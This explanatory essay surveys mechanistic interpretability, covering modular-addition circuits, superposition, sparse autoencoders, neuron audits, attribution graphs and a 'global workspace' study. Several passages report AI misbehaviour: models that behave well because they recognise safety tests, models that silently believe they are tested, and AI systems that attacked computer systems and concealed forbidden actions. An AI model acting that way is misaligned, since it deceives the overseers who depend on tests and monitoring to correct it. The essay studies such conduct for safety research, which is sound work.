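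These networks were tiny and evolved by random mutation rather than by following a gradient, so the results don't establish whether the neurons of a large trained network form separable groups. They do show that a divisible task does not guarantee a divisible network, and that the training method can affect whether the network is divisible.

Weak links between parts may also matter more than Simon hoped. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, called near-decomposability "a little optimistic", because the effects of links that cut across the parts are hard to predict. Thompson's unconnected cells, for example, must have had only a slight influence on their neighbours, but the circuit's timing was so delicate that silencing one of them badly disrupted it.

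### Understanding without separate parts

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer showed that people can understand an evolved system without dividing it into parts that each have a job. He evolved simulated agents that move left and right while objects fall towards them. One agent had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. A small network of neurons controlled it, each following an equation of this kind:

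τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here yᵢ is the state of neuron i, τᵢ sets how slowly that state changes, and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from neuron j. The function σ squeezes its input into a fixed range, θⱼ shifts the point at which neuron j responds, and Iᵢ is the input from the agent's sensors. Because each neuron's state persists and affects the others, the agent's response depends on what has just happened as well as what it senses now.

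Beer treated the state of the whole system as a point that moves through a space with one dimension for each quantity, including the positions of the agent and the object. He then studied where the point goes from different starting positions. The agent scans each object from side to side. Its movements change what it senses, which changes its movements, and it gradually settles into either staying under the object or moving away.

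Beer left open whether the agent contains anything that should be called a "circle detector". In *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, he argues that the proper unit of analysis is the brain, body and environment together. If so, it may be a mistake to look for the detector inside the network. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the study a "tour de force" and a concrete example of the understanding this approach can realistically provide.

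Beer could carry out a full analysis because he had the exact equations and only a few quantities to follow. Researchers also have the exact equations of a trained network, but a large language model computes too many activations for anyone to follow them all. To use Beer's approach, they would first have to find a small number of combined quantities that can stand in for the individual activations.

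## How far has the reverse engineering of trained networks got?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for quantities inside a network that each stand for something a person can name. They hope that finding enough of these quantities will let them read the weights much as a reverse engineer reads a compiled program.

### Weights as a program, activations as memory

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs them, and its activations to the computer's memory. A weight determines only how strongly one activation affects another, so nobody can say what it does without knowing what the two activations stand for. In the same way, a programmer learns little from "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y are.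 Someone who has only the compiled program must work out where in memory one variable ends and the next begins, and then what each one represents.

The comparison also shows why the task might be possible. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word prompts, so nobody could learn what a language model does by trying them all. Ordinary programs accept just as many inputs, but people can still understand them because the code is a finite description of what happens to every input. The weights are also a finite description, though a very long one. Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program.

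He thinks nameable variables matter even more than the separable modules that Herbert Simon expected to find in complex systems. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but one whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying". If every activation had a clear meaning, a researcher could interpret each weight separately, as a link between two activations they already understood.

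Programs usually store one thing in each byte, partly because processors handle whole bytes. Olah argues that networks have a similar tendency. Each neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own number, separately from its neighbours, which makes training more likely to give a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) its own neuron. The comparison is weakest for the many neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things, as if one byte stored several unrelated values.

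### Addition on a circle

The best-known complete success in reverse engineering involved a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a single-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to add whole numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a seven-hour clock numbered 0 to 6, five hours after 3 is 1, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7.

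The network had seen only pairs of numbers and their answers, and training had produced a method based on angles. With modulus 7, it works as follows:

1. Each number becomes a position on a circle, with seven steps to a full turn. The number 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The network represents each position by the cosine and sine of its angle.
2. The network combines these values to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. It relies on identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The total here is 411.4°, which is the same position as 51.4°, one seventh of a turn.
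3. Each possible answer gets a score, the cosine of the angle between its own position and the total. A cosine is 1 when the two positions coincide and lower when they differ.

One circle separates the answers poorly. The right answer, 1, scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 still score 0.62, and with modulus 113 the neighbours would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles at once, on which the numbers advance at different speeds, or frequencies. At frequency 2 every angle is twice as large, and at frequency 3 it is three times as large. With all three, the score of a candidate answer c to the sum a + b is

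score(c) = cos(2π(a + b − c)/7) + cos(4π(a + b − c)/7) + cos(6π(a + b − c)/7)

For 3 + 5, this gives:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

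Each wrong answer scores high at one frequency and low at the others, and only the right answer scores high at all three. The real network used five of the 56 frequencies available to it. With so few, the wrong answers no longer have equal scores, but the right answer still has the highest score.

Nanda and colleagues found the same five frequencies in the table that encodes the input numbers and in the activations of later neurons. Removing any one of the five made the predictions much worse, while removing all the other frequencies did no harm. This is as close as anyone has come to recovering a trained network's design the way chip analysts recover an adder. But the case was favourable because there are only 12,769 possible questions, the right answers are known, and mathematicians worked out the theory of such frequencies two centuries ago. The researchers could therefore recognise what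 they were looking at, as the Chipworks team recognised DES.

### The pizza method

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method that Nanda's group had found the "clock" and described a second method, the "pizza". A pizza network also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them.

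Modulo 7, four pairs of numbers add up to 1: 0 and 1, 2 and 6, 3 and 5, and 4 and 4. The halfway points of all four pairs lie on one straight line through the centre of the circle. Every other answer has its own line, so the lines cut the circle into slices, and the network can compute the answer from the line that the halfway point falls on. The signal is weak when two numbers are almost opposite each other. The halfway point of 2 and 6, for example, is only 0.22 of the way from the centre to the edge. At frequency 2 the halfway point of the same pair is 0.90 of the way out, and a pizza network, like a clock network, combines several frequencies.

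Small changes to the architecture or the random starting values could change which method a network learned, and some networks used more than one method side by side. Checking only whether the answers were right could not show whether a network used the clock or the pizza method, so Zhong and colleagues used finer evidence, including whether a network's confidence depended on how far apart the two numbers were. A correct account of the mechanism in one network may therefore be wrong for another that was trained on the same data and gives the same answers.

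### More features than neurons

For larger networks, the main obstacle seemed to be polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from its best-known explanation, superposition. This is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activation across neurons it shares with other features.

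The smallest example stores three features in two neurons:

| Feature in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 | 0 |
| Recipes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect recipes, the next layer multiplies the two activations by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the results. The sum is 1 for a recipe and −0.5 for a date or a chess game. If the layer ignores negative sums, it detects recipes perfectly, even though each neuron responds to more than one subject. If a text contains both a date and a recipe, their patterns add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the sum for each feature is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements when the features are rare enough.

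Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls how poor the prospects for interpreting single neurons once looked. In 2023 an Anthropic team had a person rate the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

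Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to untangle the features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations using many more units, of which only a few are active at a time. If x stands for the activations of one layer, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f lists the new units, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from them. W, V, b and c are numbers set by training, which tries to make the following total small:

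|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes active units, with a weight set by λ. For the two neurons in the example, an autoencoder with three units could learn one unit for dates, one for recipes and one for chess. In the one-layer language model, Anthropic's team decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units, which people found much easier to interpret than the neurons.

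An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, and the missing part may matter. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one point in a language model with an autoencoder's version usually made the model as bad at predicting the next word as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. To trace a circuit through several layers, researchers would have to insert several autoencoders, which might make the model's predictions even worse. According to Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, autoencoders can also yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so the units can look meaningful when there is nothing to find.

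### Training a network to be legible

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle by training small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to stay at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could affect very few others. This constraint was similar to the selection for short connections that had made Clune and colleagues' simulated networks modular.

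In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. To find the circuit responsible, the researchers deleted as many parts as they could, fixing each at its average activation, until what remained could still just do the task. This circuit was small enough to describe in full. One neuron becomes active on either kind of quotation mark. A second neuron's activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component, an attention head, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

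For a given loss, circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These limits make them impractical as commercial chatbots. They are useful for study because a person can follow their parts from the input to the output.

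### Were the neurons legible all along?

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped write the early papers that persuaded researchers of superposition. In October 2026 he argued that he and many others had misread the evidence. The deepest layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

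Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks fold unrelated features together when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should do this most. He found instead that their neurons covered broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one had a neuron for each kind. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for that network.

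In his view, most of the remaining oddities come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's existing function gives rise to new ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. The idea is plausible, and researchers can test it for any particular neuron by examining copies of the network saved during training. Without those copies, it carries the same risk as Dennett's way of interpreting machines, because an investigator can usually think of some path from one input to another.

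His main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each direction, or "pole", separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

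These percentages depend on how weak an activation the auditor counts. A neuron that is strongly active on the Titanic is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines of the period, so it seems to have more functions when weaker activations are included. The auditor must also decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. Looking only at strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small. He included a single score because early readers wanted one, and he advises against relying on its exact value.

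His colleagues published firmer measurements in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many blocks of neurons, the experts. For each prediction they silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

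- A second model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- The researchers silenced the neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have undone.
- The agents used the description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

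The first test is fairly easy, because a random text is seldom about the neuron's subject. The second is harder and more informative, because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Other groups had been working in the same direction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that circuits made of a language model's own neurons can have as few parts as circuits made of sparse autoencoder units. If so, researchers lose one of the main reasons for training a sparse autoencoder.

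### Neurons put to use

Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 that adds the name "John" to the output in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the Gospel writer John. From the inputs alone, the two subjects would seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the same word in both.

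They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, though a neuron might still do unrelated jobs at different moments. They also found that a single fact is usually spread across many neurons, so a researcher has to change many of them before the model gets the fact wrong. Most of these neurons stood for something related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

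A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested practical uses of neurons. Chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as directions found by training. Neurons also helped an auditor discover behaviours that somebody had hidden in a model through further training.

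Most of the "unlearning" methods that Shone and Dunlap tested, which aim to make a model forget hazardous information, appeared to hide the information rather than remove it. The models would have passed a question-and-answer test, but evidence from their neurons helped to show why they should not have. The result matters for developers who might like to promise that a model no longer holds dangerous knowledge.

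### Objections

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026), a group that posts on the website LessWrong, repeated the measurement on 23 models. The group measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent.

| Family | Sizes (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
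| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew enough that the number needed still rose in every model family. The group also noticed that Goodfire had left out one block of neurons that is always on. With that block counted, the same model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons rather than 7.8. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the text before the neurons received it.

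All this makes it harder to get from the parts to the whole. It doesn't show that individual neurons are hard to interpret, and inneratom-ai had not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent figure. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 had an accurate label, a complete account of how the model handles one token might need 286,000 labels, along with the weights that connect the neurons. A researcher with a narrower question, such as why a model named a certain city, often needs far fewer.

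Another objection concerns the texts on which the descriptions are tested. Researchers mostly want to understand a network so that they can predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) therefore calls for testing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. A description that only restates what is obvious from the prompt would add nothing. Goodfire's agents partly answered this objection by writing new texts that activated the neurons strongly, but those texts were based on the descriptions and were not meant to find cases where the descriptions fail.

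Even a network full of neurons with clear meanings can contain superposition elsewhere. The neurons in every layer of a transformer add their results to one shared list of numbers. Large models have many times more neurons than numbers in that list, so the neurons' contributions must overlap, whatever each neuron means. Cammarata's evidence concerns the neurons, where he proposes looking.

### What counts as an explained part

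The disagreement is partly about terminology. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a position paper for ICML, lists five tests that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, and points out that a unit can pass one and fail another. For example, the date neuron from earlier also responds to fractions such as "3/4", so it fails the test of responding to a coherent set of inputs, unless dates and fractions count as one set. It is only a fair detector of dates, because it gives false alarms. It easily passes the test of having a short description, since "dates and fractions" is short. It may also pass the test of having one causal role, if later layers use it only to complete years. It fails the last test, that it can't be split into simpler parts, if separate groups of weights make it respond to dates and to fractions.

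The 2023 and 2026 figures therefore measure different things. In 2023, raters gave a neuron a zero if they could not interpret it. In 2026, AI agents could run experiments on the neuron, examine its contribution to the output, and ignore its weak activations. Newer models, better tools and a more generous standard all raised the score, and nobody has published a comparison that separates their effects.

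Chip analysts offer a stricter standard. Tang and colleagues could prove that a recovered description matched a circuit for every possible input. Researchers have something similar only for tiny trained networks such as the modular adder, where they can check every input. For small weight-sparse language models, they can describe complete circuits for narrow tasks, which they test by removing the rest of the model. In models with tens of billions of weights, and according to Cammarata in some with trillions, they can say what most neurons are doing when strongly active. Descriptions of this kind recover 73 per cent of the effect in the best published test.

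Knowing what most neurons respond to is progress on mechanism, because ten years of work on language models had lacked it. It is closer to identifying the gates on a chip than to finding the adders built from them. Chip analysts group gates into larger units that do a recognisable job, such as registers and arithmetic units. Researchers have grouped neurons in this way mostly for single answers, including with diagrams called attribution graphs, and no one has done it for a whole large model.

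### Two laboratories change their aims

Nanda, whose group explained the modular adder, went on to lead the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. On 1 December 2025, he and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge its methods by measurable results.

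One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. It had measured success by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations with few active units, and it improved those scores without learning whether the units were the right ones. It learned more from testing the autoencoders on practical tasks, though many of the results were discouraging. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built from interpretable units would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders remained useful for exploring a model when nobody knew what to look for.

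The team also pointed to a success that did not require knowing how most of the model worked. Nanda opened a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the same example. Anthropic had run its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well because it recognised them. When researchers found a pattern of activation connected with this recognition and subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases, which showed that the tests had been misleading.

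DeepMind's researchers argued that near-complete reverse engineering was far out of reach, but that partial understanding was already useful. They did not call the more ambitious goal useless, and they allowed that time and investment might still make it achievable.

Anthropic followed a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what models think at other levels of detail.

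Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with disappointment. Developers rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but this method is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", and its activations may be the only record.

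### Was the ambitious aim dropped too soon?

One critic of DeepMind's announcement argued that researchers who take on only projects with a foreseeable benefit within ten years are likely to miss the most important discoveries. The critic's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have said in advance what theories of mechanics and evolution would be good for. Others answered that nearly all progress comes from modest steps, and that a field can reduce the risks from AI a good deal without a deep theory of intelligence. A few thought the laboratories should have given up on full reverse engineering years earlier.

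Another critic accepts that practical results matter but doubts that one team can pursue both aims. Methods that look inside a network take extra work, and under the pragmatic programme they are judged against methods that only read its outputs. Researchers will therefore keep the ones that improve a score, whether or not they explain anything. The critic's example was the natural language autoencoder, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a language model turns an activation pattern into a sentence or more of ordinary text, and a second copy rebuilds the pattern from that text. The two are trained together until the rebuilt pattern is close to the original.

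The method helped Anthropic's auditors notice that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that nobody can tell which part of an activation pattern led to which part of the text, and that the first copy might describe things the pattern does not contain, so they checked their main findings with independent methods. The tool is useful for prediction and control but adds little to the understanding of mechanism, so the critic has a point about what a score can hide.

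Cammarata's essay is, in effect, a third reply, though it is not addressed to either laboratory. He thinks the field stopped studying networks directly because they looked too tangled, and spent years on substitutes such as sparse autoencoders. If the neurons can be understood, researchers can study the network directly again, using AI agents to run experiments on far more neurons than people could. That would answer much of DeepMind's case, which rested on how little the substitutes had delivered. It would not answer Lindsey's, because even a feasible plan to explain a whole model may take longer than 18 months, and the incidents that worry him have already happened.

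## What do the methods of biology reveal about a trained network?

In 1889, Oskar Minkowski and Joseph von Mering removed a dog's pancreas, and the dog developed diabetes. About thirty years later, researchers in Toronto lowered a diabetic dog's blood sugar with an extract of the organ. Doctors were soon treating patients with insulin, decades before anyone knew its structure or how cells respond to it.

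Biologists often study an organism by observing it, removing or silencing a part (ablation), stimulating or restoring one, and comparing individuals that differ. They can explain one thing the organism does without understanding most of it.

Researchers can do all of this with a trained network. Explaining one answer at a time is also a more modest aim than recovering the whole design. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) argued that training resembles evolution because a simple process produces intricate mechanisms. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

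### A stand-in that people can read

The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model, called a replacement model, because they considered the model's own neurons too tangled to trace. They used a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). In a transformer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and blocks of neurons process it at each position. The researchers kept the model's attention unchanged and trained a second network to imitate the output of the neuron blocks. This network works much like a sparse autoencoder and has 30 million units, which the researchers call features and label by looking at the texts that activate them.

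Replacement models imitate the original only roughly. The best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as that model about half the time. Researchers at Goodfire later reached 59 per cent in a replication.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the imitation. They run the original model on the prompt, record where its attention goes and the imitation's error at each step, and add those errors back to the imitation as fixed amounts. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though possibly by different means. Nobody can interpret the errors, but their size shows how much the explanation leaves out.

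With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (strength of the connection from s to t)

If a "Dallas" feature had an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it would contribute 2 to that feature. An attribution graph shows each active feature as a point and each contribution as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about a fifth. The remaining graph may still have tens of thousands of arrows, and a person then groups related features by hand.

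The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by changing features in that model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

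Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to particular tokens, which is sometimes the most important step.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

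At school, people learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The graph for 36 + 59 showed something else. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately, at the same time:

| Route | Intermediate step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

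The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

The intermediate steps are there for a mathematical reason. Suppose a single feature had to detect that two numbers add up to 5, using only one contribution from the first number, u, and one from the second, v. Whatever the contributions are,

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Before it can represent the sum, the network therefore needs features that work like a memorised addition table, each responding to a particular combination such as "ends in 6 and ends in 9".

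Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes by suppressing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, which kept the rough size of the sum but ended in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, although by the same logic it should have been 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiments support the claim that there are two routes, but the effect of damaging one was not exactly what the graph predicted.

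The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sums. In one of them, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Someone who had tested the feature only on written sums would have had too narrow an idea of what it does, and naturalists have a similar reason to watch animals outside the laboratory.

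When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and its ability to add had developed separately. A model's own account of how it reached an answer is therefore poor evidence of its mechanism, even when the answer is right.

### Wrong answers under "harm pressure"

In a short study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and two colleagues followed one behaviour from observation to intervention. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent (62 questions). The model still answered, but it often chose the wrong option.

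One of three explanations the researchers considered was that the harmful statement changes which answer the model represents as true. To check, they looked at a feature that normally marks the correct answer. In about 93 per cent of cases, it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one.

Another possible explanation was that a later part of the network reversed the choice. In that case, the attention heads that select an answer should still have favoured the correct option, but they often didn't. This left the third explanation, that something was interfering with those heads.

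An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions with the highest scores. Normally, a feature for needing an answer (in the query) and the feature for a correct answer (in the key) raise the score of the right option. Under harm pressure, a second pair of features lowers it. One, which the researchers called "refuse and redirect", is in the query, and the other marks harmful content in the key. With invented numbers, the effect might look like this:

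| Effect on the score | Correct option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct answer" with "need an answer" | +4 | +1 |
| "Harm detected" with "refuse and redirect" | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The model chooses the wrong option by a narrow margin, although nothing has marked that option as true. The overall accuracy of 48.1 per cent, which is close to chance, also fits this explanation. A model that reliably recognised the right answer and then picked the other one would have scored close to zero.

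Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. The researchers got the same result when they suppressed it only in the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers, which is good evidence that the feature acts through those heads. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not work consistently, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The researchers suggest that the network may detect harm in many places, so other features still detect it when one is suppressed.

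Anthropic asks readers to treat the study like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. The researchers used the same 129 questions to find the feature and to test it, so a new set would make a stronger test. Still, they ruled out two reasonable explanations and could largely reverse the behaviour. The base model, before post-training, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements, so post-training must have made a difference. The researchers could not tell whether post-training created the mechanism or put an existing one to a new use.

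### A workspace of unspoken words

Biologists also explain things at levels above the wiring. A doctor can explain fainting by a drop in blood pressure without describing any cells. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* announced a similar explanation for Claude, based on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, most processes in the brain run separately and without awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read.

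Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something that plays this part in a language model. They took no position on whether models have experiences. They began with the words a model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

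J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

word scores = U × J × h

Here h is the list of activations at the layer, and U is the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores. The full method also rescales the numbers. Averaging over many prompts shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than its effect in one context. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

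Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 two-step questions, and the answer that matched the new word ranked first in 70 per cent of cases with Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

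These word patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and typically about 25 are active at once. But they influence this kind of reasoning far more than their small share suggests. In another test, the researchers found the pattern for an unspoken intermediate idea without using the lens, then split it into a part made of word patterns and a much larger remainder. Swapping the word part for that of another idea changed the answer to match the new idea in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the remainder. When the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the word patterns further on in the model, swapping it changed the answer in only 6 per cent of cases.

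Neurologists learn a lot from injuries that destroy one ability and spare another. The researchers produced a similar split in Sonnet 4.5, which depended on the workspace to name a passage's language but not to write in it. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

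Removing the ten strongest word patterns at each position, across many layers, had a similar effect. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify text as positive or negative. It also did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold intermediate results in the workspace.

The lens finds only ideas that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate to one another. In a test of whether one swap would work for many questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent, the expected answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

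### What the neuroscientists made of it

Anthropic invited outsiders to respond, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the workspace in the brain. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues call swapping the contents of the workspace an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

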